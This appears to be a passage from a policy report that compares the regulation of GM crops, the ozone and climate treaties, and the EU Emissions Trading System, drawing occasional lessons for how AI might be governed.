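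US regulators worked on the principle that a gene isn't dangerous just because a scientist inserted it, so agencies should examine the resulting plant rather than the method. The FDA applied this most consistently. In 1992 it announced that food from GM plants would follow the same rules as other food. Companies are responsible for the safety of what they sell. They nearly always consult the FDA before sale, but the consultation is voluntary and does not count as approval. A plant that makes an insecticide, however, needs the EPA's permission before it can be sold.

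USDA's rules depended quite heavily on how a crop was engineered, although the US system was supposed to ignore the method. According to USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), the agency's authority comes from laws against plant pests. An engineered organism falls under its rules if the donor of the DNA, the recipient or the carrier is a plant pest, or if officials have reason to believe that the result is one. Most early GM crops qualified because scientists used *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that causes tumours in plants, to carry the new genes into the cell. A company that shot the same gene into the cell on metal particles, using no DNA from a pest, could produce much the same plant without USDA's permission. In 2011 USDA accepted for this reason that a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass from the Scotts company was outside its rules.

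A developer must get a permit before moving a covered plant between states or planting it outdoors. If the plant meets certain criteria, the developer can instead notify USDA and follow set standards. To sell seed freely, the developer must then petition for "nonregulated status" and show that the plant poses no plant pest risk. If USDA agrees, the plant no longer requires permits or notifications.

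### The European directives

The European Community adopted its first directive on the deliberate release of GM organisms in 1990 and replaced it with a stricter one in 2001. Both apply to organisms whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. An applicant submits a risk assessment, and the authorities decide whether the organism may enter the market. The 2001 directive limited each approval to ten years and required monitoring after release. Regulations in 2003 added a central approval procedure for GM food and feed, and rules on labelling and tracing.

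How Europe regulates a crop depends heavily on the method used to produce it. Oil from GM soybeans may be chemically identical to ordinary soybean oil, but European shops have to label it. A breeder can make oilseed rape tolerate a herbicide either by inserting a bacterial gene or by treating seeds with a chemical that causes random mutations. Only the first plant needs authorisation as a GM organism, because the directives exempt older methods of inducing mutations. Both plants may pose similar problems in the field, such as passing their tolerance to related weeds.

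Regulating products by the technique used to make them still has some merit. When a technique is new, nobody knows which characteristics of the product will matter, but an inspector can usually find out which technique a company used. The EU AI Act relies partly on a similar trigger, the amount of computation used to train a model. However, the technique may be a poor guide to the danger, in which case the law needs a way to exempt products that prove harmless.

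### One maize in both systems

In the 1990s Pioneer, an American seed company, and its partner Mycogen developed a maize called 1507. It contains a bacterial gene for a protein that kills certain caterpillars, and it tolerates a herbicide. In the United States the companies ran field trials, petitioned the USDA in 2000, consulted the FDA about food safety and applied to the EPA to register the protein as an insecticide. All three agencies had finished their reviews by mid-2001.

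The same year, Pioneer and Mycogen applied through Spain to have the maize grown in Europe. The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the EU on such risks, gave a favourable opinion in 2005 and had to update it several times. The European Commission then delayed putting the matter to ministers until the EU's General Court ruled in 2013 that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. When ministers discussed the application in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed it. Under the EU's system of weighted votes, this was not enough to reject it, so the decision returned to the Commission, which has never authorised cultivation. But the EU approved imports of the same maize for feed in 2005 and for food in 2006.

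This application was unusually slow. A 2017 study by Smart, Blum and Wesseler found that the American process took an average of 2,467 days for crops approved between 1998 and 2015, and the European process took an average of 1,763 days for those approved between 1996 and 2015. The American figure includes the field trials, and nearly all the European approvals were for imports, so the difference does not mean that it was easier to get a crop planted in Europe.

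The best-known cost estimate comes from a 2011 survey by the consultancy Phillips McDougall of six large companies. The companies spent an average of $136 million and 13 years bringing a new trait to market, including about $35 million on regulatory tests and registration. These figures combine costs from several countries, so they do not give a separate cost for the US or European system. An industry association commissioned the survey, and its members had an interest in lighter rules.

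### The European halt and the trade dispute

Pioneer had applied during a halt on approvals that no European law provided for. The EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing, and other governments took a similar position. Unlike the biologists' pause of 1974, the halt had no date for a decision, and a company could not end it by providing more evidence about its own crop.

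The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In 2006, the WTO panel held that the EU's halt on approvals had caused undue delay and that bans in six countries lacked an adequate risk assessment. It did not decide whether GM crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval for them. The ruling was therefore narrower than Stephan's *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs* suggests when it says the panel found against the Europeans on all major issues.

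By then the EU had resumed approvals, so it could comply without changing the system. Stephan attributes the continuing standoff to evenly matched economic power and deep-rooted differences. In the following years, member states repeatedly failed to reach the majority needed to accept or reject an application. Mampuys (2021), in *The Deadlock in European GM Crop Authorisations as a Wicked Problem*, attributes this deadlock to the system's design and argues for bringing politics back into the decision. In a sense the EU had already done so in 2015, when it let governments refuse cultivation on their own territory for reasons other than safety. Seventeen countries and parts of two others opted out that year.

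### Gene editing and the new European law

The 2001 directive predates CRISPR, which can change a single letter of DNA without adding anything from another species. It was unclear whether a plant altered in this way counted as a GM organism or fell under the directive's exemption for mutated plants. In July 2018, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that organisms made with the new techniques fall within the GM rules, and that the exemption covers only older methods with a long safety record. A plant with one deliberate change therefore needed full authorisation, even though a plant with thousands of random mutations caused by radiation did not.

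This was a conceptual vacuum in Moor's sense, and the court filled it by reading the directive as a precautionary law. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes the long revision that followed. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the new regulation on 17 June 2026. It came into force on 16 July but will not apply until 17 July 2028, so edited plants remain under the existing rules until then. The European Commission still has to adopt the detailed requirements for verifying which plants qualify for lighter treatment.

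The regulation covers plants made by targeted mutation or by inserting genes from the same plant's breeding pool, and it sorts them by the characteristics of the final plant. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels, bans in organic production* summarises the two categories. NGT-1 plants have a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once the authorities have verified this, they will treat the plant like a conventional one, although its seed bags must carry a label and organic farmers may not use it. NGT-2 plants have more extensive changes and will still need a risk assessment and authorisation.

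Parliament insisted that no plant engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce an insecticide could qualify as NGT-1, however small the change. Maize 1507 would not benefit from the reform in any case, because its new genes come from other organisms. The regulation also leaves out edited farm animals and microorganisms, a gap that Regnault-Roger and colleagues criticise.

### The American rules in late 2026

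The United States had tried a similar reform in 2020, when USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) issued the SECURE rule, which based oversight on an organism's properties rather than on how it was made. In December 2024 a federal court in California struck the rule down because APHIS had broken the law on how agencies make rules. The older regulations returned and still governed the department's oversight in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026).

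The EU has adopted a law that regulates at least some edited crops based on the final plant, while USDA again bases its regulation on whether the developer used a plant pest. USDA wants to change this. Companies now have to petition for each insertion, but in February 2026 APHIS outlined an "Efficiency Rule" under which one successful petition would also cover later insertions of the same kind. In May USDA asked the public whether it should continue to distinguish engineered organisms from conventional ones at all.

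Meanwhile, companies are using the old procedure. In November 2026, APHIS opened public comment on a petition from Pioneer for another insect-resistant maize, COR121. Bergeson & Campbell's *APHIS Seeks Comment On Petition Seeking Determination Of Nonregulated Status For Corn* (2026) reports that APHIS had already drafted an assessment that COR121 was unlikely to pose a greater plant pest risk than the unmodified maize. Comments close on 8 January 2027. Duane Morris' *Milk-Protein Soybeans And Fern-Derived Insect Resistance* (2026) describes a second petition, for a soybean that makes cow's milk proteins. Duane Morris also reports that many in the industry find the restored rules more burdensome than the rule the court struck down.

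### The Cartagena Protocol

Because the two systems disagreed, countries that imported seed needed a way to decide for themselves. The Cartagena Protocol, which governments adopted in 2000 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, gives them a procedure called advance informed agreement. Before the first shipment of a living modified organism for release into the environment, such as seed for planting, the exporter must notify the importing country. That country has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to decide, based on a risk assessment. It can consent, attach conditions, refuse or ask for more information, and its silence does not count as consent. Grain for food, feed or processing goes through a lighter procedure, so the strictest rules do not cover most of the trade by volume.

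The precaution clause lets an importing country act to avoid a potential harm even without scientific certainty about its extent. It permits a refusal but doesn't require one, so it falls short of the affirmative duty Wilson wanted for emerging technologies.

The Protocol has more than 170 parties, but several large exporters of GM crops, including the United States, Canada and Argentina, have not joined. In the trade dispute, the EU asked the WTO panel to take the Protocol into account, but the panel declined because the complaining countries were not bound by it.

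Wilson judged the Protocol too narrow for catastrophic risk because it mostly covers organisms that someone intends to ship. A laboratory can create a dangerous virus without sending it anywhere. If the virus escapes across a border, the relevant article requires the laboratory's country to notify the states that may be affected, but by then the notice may be of little use. The Protocol requires governments to assess and manage risks but lets each decide which risks are acceptable. That may be tolerable for maize, since a country can avoid at least some of the risk by refusing the seed, but refusing imports would not protect it from an escaped virus.

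He probably read the scope a little too narrowly. Article 2 requires parties to ensure that even the development and handling of modified organisms prevents or reduces risks to biodiversity, and it does not mention borders. But it sets no standard for laboratories, so his conclusion still holds. A supplementary agreement on liability, which came into force in 2018, deals mainly with damage that has already happened.

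The table compares both systems and the Protocol on the five questions. Its European column gives the rules that apply until July 2028.

| Question | United States | European Union | Cartagena Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the rule cover? | Engineered organisms with a link to a plant pest; pesticides; food | Organisms made by genetic engineering, including gene editing | Living modified organisms that cross borders |
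| At what stage? | Before field trials, and before the sale of plants that make insecticides | Before field trials, import and sale | Before the first shipment for release |
| What must the developer or exporter do? | Get a permit or notify USDA; register any pesticide; consulting the FDA is voluntary | Assess the risk, obtain authorisation, then label, trace and monitor | Notify the importing country and wait for consent |
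| Who checks? | USDA, EPA and FDA | National authorities, the European Food Safety Authority and the Commission | The importing country |
| What follows a breach? | Fines, seizure or recall | Withdrawal from the market and national penalties | No international fine; the importing country can ask for the removal of an illegal shipment |

StarLink maize exposed a weakness in American regulation in 2000. The EPA had allowed farmers to grow it only for animal feed and industrial use, because the agency could not rule out that the maize's insecticidal protein caused allergies. Campaigners then found it in taco shells. Food companies recalled hundreds of products, and the developer gave up the maize's registration. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tested people who had reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that the protein was responsible. The EPA's restriction depended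 on farmers and grain merchants keeping StarLink apart from identical-looking maize, and nobody was tracing the grain closely enough to see that they had failed.

### Grotto's warning and the opposite reading

Tait (2018), in *Risk Governance of Genetically Modified Crops in Europe*, observes that people often cite GM crops as a failure of risk governance, but there is little agreement on what the failure was. The case can therefore easily be used to support nearly opposite lessons for AI.

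Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, compares AI with GM organisms in *Genetically Modified Organisms* (2019), which he calls a precautionary tale for AI governance. He describes GM organisms as a long-awaited technology that most scientists and policy elites consider safe, while some commentators warn of a planet-wide catastrophe. This description would also fit AI. He warns that official assurances of safety did not produce public acceptance of GM organisms.

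The British experience supports this. For a decade after vets identified mad cow disease in 1986, the government and the cattle industry treated it as much the same as scrapie, a sheep disease assumed to be harmless to humans. But people caught a fatal brain disease from cattle. Issues in Science and Technology's *Regulating Genetic Engineering* gives this history as background to British attitudes. Ministers admitted the probable link in March 1996, and the first large shipments of GM soybeans reached Europe that autumn, mixed with ordinary ones. Consumers had just learned that official assurances about mad cow disease were wrong when they received another assurance, about food they could not identify or avoid.

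British shoppers did accept some GM food. From 1996 two British supermarkets sold a purée made from GM tomatoes, clearly labelled and cheaper than its rivals, and it sold well until the general controversy over GM food ended sales in 1999. This suggests that choice and a visible benefit mattered more to shoppers than the safety assessment. The analogy with AI is therefore limited, because the GM soybeans mainly benefited farmers, whereas chatbot users can see what they get from the technology. Public opinion of AI could still change quickly. *Go Mobilize*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that trigger events were crucial to Europe's turn towards regulation and treats the possibility of similar events in AI as a key uncertainty.

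The opposite reading is that Europe gave up large benefits to avoid a harm that nobody has demonstrated. In 2014, Klümper and Qaim combined the results of 147 studies and found that GM crops had on average raised yields by 22 percent and reduced chemical pesticide use by 37 percent. The gains were larger in developing countries, so European farmers would probably have gained less. In 2016, the US National Academies compared health trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food for two decades, with those in Western Europe, where they had eaten little. They found no pattern of illness attributable to GM food. USDA likewise reports that decades of assessments have revealed no plant pest risks specific to GM crops.

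This evidence about health is fairly strong, because the two continents are a rough natural experiment. Europe's extra precaution seems to have added very little safety. It did give consumers a choice, which many wanted for its own sake and which a count of illnesses does not measure. The comparison does not show that crops needed no rules, since American developers also had to satisfy regulators. It also involves plants that had already passed an assessment, so it provides little evidence about a technology whose worst failure could be catastrophic.

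In a 2025 Microsoft Research podcast that also considered lessons for AI, Alta Charo, a professor of law and bioethics, described US biotechnology policy as regulating the applications of a technology rather than the technology itself. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI rules should apply where people use the systems. But USDA requires crop developers to get a permit, or at least notify the department, before the first outdoor trial, often years before they have anything to sell. The equivalent for AI would be requiring developers to get permission before testing a new model on a network connected to the outside world, even if they never released it.

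## The ozone treaty and the Kyoto Protocol

A country can refuse a shipment of GM seed, but it cannot keep out a gas that spreads through the whole atmosphere. For both ozone loss and climate change, governments first adopted a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves specific duties to later agreements. They then adopted a protocol with numerical limits. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has almost eliminated the main chemicals it covers. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 never bound the United States, then the largest emitter of greenhouse gases, and Canada later withdrew.

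### How the Montreal Protocol works

Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans because the gases were neither flammable nor poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which blocks the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to protect the ozone layer but did not limit any chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later.

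The first version of the Montreal Protocol was a compromise. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the United States wanted to cut CFCs by 95 percent and the European Community wanted to freeze them. They agreed to halve CFCs by 1998 and to freeze halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. The current text, UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, sets separate limits for nine groups of ozone-depleting chemicals, including the pesticide methyl bromide.

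The limits apply to both a country's production and its consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 therefore consumes 70. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), the economist Scott Barrett thinks this definition matters a good deal. If the treaty limited only production, a member could close its factories and buy the same chemicals from a country outside the treaty.

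The parties have two ways to tighten the rules. For a chemical already on the list, they can adopt an "adjustment", which binds every party without new ratification. According to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), they did this in London in June 1990, based on assessments the treaty requires, and the changes took effect the following March. The London meeting set 2000 as the end date for CFCs, and a 1992 meeting moved it up to 1996 for rich countries. To add a new chemical, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

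Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN Environment Programme during the negotiations, later called the ozone treaty a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to *Climate action whose time is here* in The New Indian Express. The NIH had done the reverse with recombinant DNA, starting with strict rules and then relaxing them. Both approaches worked because officials had regular opportunities to change the rules when the evidence changed.

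The treaty also bans trade between members and non-members in the listed chemicals and in products that contain them. A country that stayed outside would lose its foreign suppliers of CFCs, and its refrigerator makers would lose customers abroad. The negotiators considered also banning trade in goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, but experts found this impracticable. Barrett reports that members never had to impose the trade restrictions, because the threat was enough.

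India and China fairly objected that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90 percent of its CFCs. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a Multilateral Fund financed by rich countries paid their compliance costs. The fund had received $2.27 billion by July 2007.

### Results and the Kigali Amendment

Every country has ratified the original treaty. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. Sunstein notes that their concentration in the atmosphere has fallen since 1994. A UN speech in EIN Presswire's *Protecting the ozone layer for people, nature and climate stability* estimates that the treaty will be preventing about two million skin cancers a year by 2030, and that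 Antarctic ozone will return to its pre-1980 state around 2066. These projections depend on models of a world without the treaty, so they are less certain than the fall in ozone-depleting substances.

The phase-out figure relies on government reports, which scientists can compare with measurements of the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years although reported production was close to zero. They traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted against illegal production.

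CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. Barrett cites a 2007 study in which Guus Velders and colleagues found that the Montreal Protocol had already cut greenhouse-gas emissions by four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol aimed to. But many manufacturers had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but warm the planet. In Rwanda in October 2016, the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs by 80 to 85 percent by 2047. Full compliance could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

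Kyoto had covered HFCs too. It let rich countries buy credits from projects that cut emissions in developing ones. Factories that destroyed HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants, could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerants. Barrett cites an estimate that destroying the gas could have cost less than €100 million, saving €4.6 billion in credits. In 2008 he suggested that a separate agreement in the style of Montreal would control such industrial gases better, and governments adopted roughly that in 2016.

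The Kigali Amendment also has weaknesses. By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's news report *Rwanda*. That month the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, including $335 million carried over. The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to an earlier allAfrica report. KT Press describes a gap between the HFC-23 emissions that countries report and those that scientists infer from the atmosphere. Campaigners cited in KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* also point to illegal trade and to rising emissions of nitrous oxide, an ozone-depleting gas that the treaty does not limit.

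### The Kyoto Protocol

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change aimed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. It set no binding limits on emissions, mainly because the United States opposed them. The Kyoto Protocol then gave each industrialised country a fixed target for 2008–2012. The United States was to cut its emissions by 7 percent from 1990 levels, the European Union by 8 percent, and Japan and Canada by 6 percent. The targets covered carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and three kinds of industrial gas, and countries could trade their allowances. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets.

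In July 1997, before the final negotiations, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution that the United States should sign a climate treaty only if it would not seriously harm the US economy and if any limits on rich countries' emissions came with new limits for developing countries in the same period. Sunstein observes that even the Montreal Protocol had not met the second condition. The Clinton administration signed Kyoto in 1998 but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol came into force in 2005 without the United States.

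Several Kyoto targets required little effort. Russia had to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level, but by 1997 its economy had shrunk so much that they were already 30 percent lower. It could sell the unused allowances, which critics called "hot air". If Japan bought them, it would meet its target on paper, but global emissions would not fall.

The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing a target was weak. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country also had to agree to its next target, so it could demand one generous enough to cancel the penalty, or decline to take part. Other members could suspend its right to trade allowances, but that would change the price of allowances and hurt some of them. The Protocol also required an amendment before any penalty could be binding, and the parties never adopted one. In Policy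 Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), Barrett concluded that the limits were "more political than legal".

Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30 percent above its Kyoto target. In December 2011 its government announced that it was leaving the Protocol, which allowed any party to withdraw on a year's notice. The withdrawal was therefore lawful, and it took effect in December 2012, before anyone could rule on Canada's final emissions.

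The countries that stayed in the protocol did better than critics expected. Sunstein, using data from 2003, predicted that most EU members would miss their targets. But Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen studied the final accounts in 2016 and found that all 36 countries that fully participated had complied, nine of them by acquiring credits or allowances. Kyoto's main defect was therefore that it made only modest demands on a limited group of countries. Barrett had pointed out that global emissions would keep rising even if every country joined and complied. Kyoto's successor, the Paris Agreement, lets each country choose its own target.

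The five questions show where the designs differ.

| Question | Montreal Protocol, with Kigali | Kyoto Protocol, 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the rule cover? | Production and consumption of listed chemicals | Six kinds of greenhouse gas from industrialised countries |
| At what stage? | When a company makes or trades the chemical | When the gas enters the atmosphere |
| What must the state do? | Follow the schedule, license trade, report data | Stay within its target or acquire allowances or credits, report data |
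| Who checks? | The treaty's secretariat and a committee of parties; scientists can test reports against the atmosphere | Expert review teams and a compliance committee |
| What follows a breach? | Assistance, warnings, then possible loss of treaty privileges, including trade | A larger cut next time and no selling of allowances; the country may also leave |

The Montreal Protocol's limits apply at the factory and the border, where a government can count tonnes of a chemical, while the Kyoto Protocol's apply to the combined greenhouse gas emissions of every car, power station and farm in a country.

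### Sunstein's figures

Sunstein argues that the United States based its decisions on what each treaty seemed to be worth to it. His Montreal figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency and are in billions of 1985 dollars. His Kyoto figures rely on work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer and are in billions of 1990 dollars.

| Effect on the United States | Montreal, all parties | Montreal, US alone | Kyoto, all parties | Kyoto, US alone |
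|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | 0 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 | −313 | −325 |

The large benefits of the Montreal Protocol are mostly avoided deaths. The agency projected over five million American skin-cancer deaths by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if the world halved its CFCs. If the United States had acted alone, it would still have gained about $65 for every dollar spent, largely because it would have delayed the loss of ozone. The loss by 2050 would have been 10.4 percent instead of 15.7. By 2100, other countries' emissions would have offset nearly all of this gain, and the loss would have been 49 percent instead of 50, compared with 1.2 percent under the treaty.

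Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that Kyoto's benefits would be small because they expected it to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. Their cost estimates ranged from $91 billion, if the whole world traded allowances, to $852 billion with no effective trading. Even at the lowest cost, the American benefit would have had to be more than seven times larger to break even.

The rule behind the table compares *C*, what a state pays for its own cuts, with *b*, what it gains from those cuts alone, and *B*, what it gains if every party complies. If *b* is greater than *C*, the state should act even without a treaty, as the United States could have done on ozone. If *B* is less than *C*, it should stay out unless others pay or penalise it, which was the American position on Kyoto. If *C* falls between *b* and *B*, the state faces a prisoner's dilemma, in which it gains from full cooperation but would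 gain more by leaving the cuts to others. Sunstein argues that neither treaty put the United States in that position, although a better climate treaty might.

His estimates describe what American officials believed at the time, and he does not endorse them as the true costs of climate change. Later work, such as Britain's Stern Review of 2006, found much greater damage. The uneven distribution of the damage is a further obstacle. In the projections he cites, 2.5°C of warming would cost India 4.9 percent of its income but the United States 0.45 percent and China 0.22 percent. Orszag and Dinan (2008), of the US Congressional Budget Office, agreed in a reply to Sunstein that a worldwide scheme using economic incentives would make cuts cheaper, but doubted it would much change who benefits from them.

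On the same estimates, Kyoto would have cost the world as a whole more than it gained, so even a perfectly altruistic United States might have refused it. The refusal alone therefore does not show that the United States acted from self-interest. Sunstein acknowledges this and relies on the record of the deliberations. In 1987 a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which looked at costs and benefits to Americans, helped to settle a dispute within the Reagan administration over CFCs. This is good evidence that self-interest mattered for Montreal, but the evidence for Kyoto is weaker because the Senate voted before the treaty had final terms.

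### Barrett's theory of self-enforcing treaties

No world government exists to make states keep their promises, so a treaty has to make keeping them worthwhile. Barrett (1994) showed with two formal models that such agreements can do little when many countries share a resource. Using a later model, Barrett (1997) found in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but that the limit may be below three or may be 200 or more, depending on the problem.

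In a simplified example with invented numbers, each country can make a cut that costs it 10 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 3. A country acting alone loses 7. In an agreement among four, each country gets a benefit of 12 at a cost of 10, for a net gain of 2. If one leaves, the other three would each get a benefit of only 9 by continuing, which is less than their cost, so they stop. The country that left then loses its net gain of 2, so the agreement holds.

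Now suppose there are ten members, each with a profit of 20. If one leaves, the other nine still do better by continuing than by stopping. The country that left pays nothing and collects 27. The nine can threaten to stop, but everyone knows they would hurt themselves by doing so. Members keep leaving until four remain.

If a trade ban means that a country loses 10 in trade by leaving, it ends up with 17 instead of the 20 it would get by staying, and the agreement among ten holds. But the members must be willing to impose the ban. Under Montreal they had a reason to, because the ban also stopped CFC production from moving to non-members.

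Barrett doubted that climate negotiators could copy the ozone treaty's trade restrictions. An effective border charge would require officials to calculate the emissions from making each product, which can differ greatly even between identical products. A cruder ban might start a trade war. He recommended separate but linked agreements for particular gases and industries, so that the hardest part of the problem would not limit enforcement of the rest.

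### Other explanations

The ozone treaty's success also has simpler explanations than its design. CFCs had substitutes, only a few companies made CFCs, the ozone hole frightened people, and industry came to support regulation. Barrett himself calls the starting conditions unusually favourable, so the treaty's design was not the only reason it succeeded.

Substitutes mattered, and their availability depended partly on earlier action by consumers and government. American consumers more than halved their demand for aerosol sprays after the warnings of the 1970s, and the government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. These changes gave American firms a reason to look for alternatives and less to lose from a treaty. The availability of substitutes is best understood as part of the cost in Sunstein's rule, and government policy can lower that cost. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*,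 models climate agreements on this basis, with countries choosing both their emissions and their investment in green technology.

The small number of producers helped the ozone treaty because officials had few factories to watch and the same companies could sell replacements for the chemicals they stopped selling. Coal companies had no comparable prospect. Magraw (2008) criticises Sunstein for underestimating this kind of difference, since far more activities cause climate change and addressing it requires much deeper changes.

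The ozone hole is less convincing as the main cause of the treaty. Scientists reported it in 1985, but the United States had banned most CFC sprays seven years earlier and had supported international controls since 1983. European governments knew about the hole and still wanted only a freeze. The hole probably sped up and strengthened the agreement, especially through its effect in the United States, where the Senate voted 80–2 in 1987 for aggressive action.

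DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, called the ozone theory "purely speculative" in the 1970s but supported an international freeze in 1986. Sunstein thinks public relations and the prospect of selling substitutes were likely reasons, but says the motives remain unclear. The British company ICI resisted controls for longer, then also saw an opportunity to sell substitutes. These reversals support the argument from costs, since the companies changed position when their own prospects changed. Governments did the same. Britain, which had protected ICI's exports, was cautious about ozone controls but became a leading supporter of Kyoto, when its emissions were already falling.

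Canada and Australia are the hardest cases for the cost explanation. Canada ratified Kyoto although its target was at least as demanding as the American one. Australia refused to ratify until 2007, although its target allowed an 8 percent increase in emissions and it was within that limit once forests and land use were counted. *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change* compares countries that ratified with those that did not, and considers elections, leaders' moral commitments and political institutions alongside cost. These other factors may explain why Canada joined, but cost better explains why it left. Japan also faced a difficult target, but it stayed in and acquired emissions credits even though the penalty for missing the target was weak.

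## The Paris Agreement and national climate laws

Wilson correctly listed climate change among the global risks that international law already regulates. Almost every country has accepted a duty to plan cuts in its greenhouse gas emissions and report on them, and a European power station must pay a fine for any tonne it emits without a permit. But the Paris Agreement of 2015 does not oblige any country to reach its own target, and in 2026 the United States repealed its federal limits on greenhouse gases from road vehicles and most of those on power plants.

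### What the treaties require

The firmest duties in the 1992 framework convention require each party to compile an inventory of its emissions and report on its climate policies. Governments meet every year at a Conference of the Parties (COP) to negotiate further steps. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American withdrawal notes that every country eventually signed the convention and the United States was the first industrialised country to ratify it.

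The Paris Agreement added a goal of holding warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Unlike under Kyoto, each government writes its own plan, called a nationally determined contribution. The treaty legally requires governments to submit a plan, submit a new one every five years, report on progress, and take domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" their plans. A government that takes such measures but misses its target has not broken the treaty for that reason alone.

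The negotiators chose the Paris Agreement's verbs carefully. On the last day in Paris, the American delegation noticed that the final draft said rich countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets, not "should" as the Americans had expected. A binding target would probably have needed the Senate's consent, which President Obama had little chance of getting. The secretariat read out the change to "should" as a technical correction, and the conference adopted the agreement.

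Experts review each country's reports. If a country has not submitted a plan, a committee that the treaty describes as non-punitive can raise the matter with its government. Every five years the parties conduct a global stocktake, which compares their combined efforts with the temperature goal. They completed the first in 2023, and the next is due in 2028.

### One country's plan, 2020 to 2025

Britain's record shows how little the treaty requires of a government that follows the procedure. In December 2020 Britain pledged to cut its emissions to at least 68 percent below their 1990 level by 2030, a target no other country had to approve. In 2022 it resubmitted the plan with more explanation but the same target. The 2023 stocktake found that the world's plans were collectively inadequate, but it did not assign any country a share of the shortfall. Britain completed the cycle by filing a progress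 report in December 2024 and a new plan in January 2025, which promised a cut of at least 81 percent by 2035.

Britain had done what the treaty required, but nobody yet knew whether it would meet the 2030 target. In July 2024 the Climate Change Committee, the government's statutory adviser, found credible plans for only a third of the cuts needed to meet it.

The stronger pressure came from Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which sets legal limits on emissions for successive five-year periods and requires ministers to prepare policies to meet them. Campaigners sued, and the High Court ruled in 2022 and 2024 that the government's plans did not satisfy the Act. Ministers had to write a new plan, which they published in October 2025. The court could enforce the duty to plan because Parliament had written it into domestic law, but a later Parliament could repeal that duty.

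Many countries missed the February 2025 deadline for new plans. By the end of September, after the UN had extended the deadline for including plans in its annual assessment, only 60 of 193 parties had submitted or announced targets for 2035, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. About two thirds of countries had submitted plans by the time of the UN's October 2026 assessment. The requirement to submit a plan is legally binding, but the only consequence of ignoring it is a discussion with the committee.

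### The EU Emissions Trading System

The European Union puts duties directly on companies. Its Emissions Trading System, which started in 2005, covers power stations, heavy industry, flights within Europe and, since 2024, large ships. The EU caps their total emissions and lowers the cap each year. It then issues permits, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent amount of another gas. Companies receive some permits free, buy others at auction and can trade them. Each September, a company must hand over enough permits to cover its independently verified emissions from the previous year.

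Suppose a cement works emits 500,000 tonnes but holds only 480,000 permits. At €70 each, the missing 20,000 would cost €1.4 million. If the company doesn't buy them in time, it is fined €100 per tonne, adjusted for inflation since 2013, which comes to at least €2 million. It must still hand over the missing permits the following year, so the fine isn't an alternative price for polluting, which Kyoto's weak penalty in effect was.

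A strict penalty achieves little if the cap is too generous. Governments issued so many permits in the first trading period that companies could comply without changing much, and the permit price fell almost to zero in 2007. The EU later tightened the cap and withdrew surplus permits from the market, and the price reached about €100 in early 2023. By 2024, emissions from the power stations and factories in the system were about half their 2005 level.

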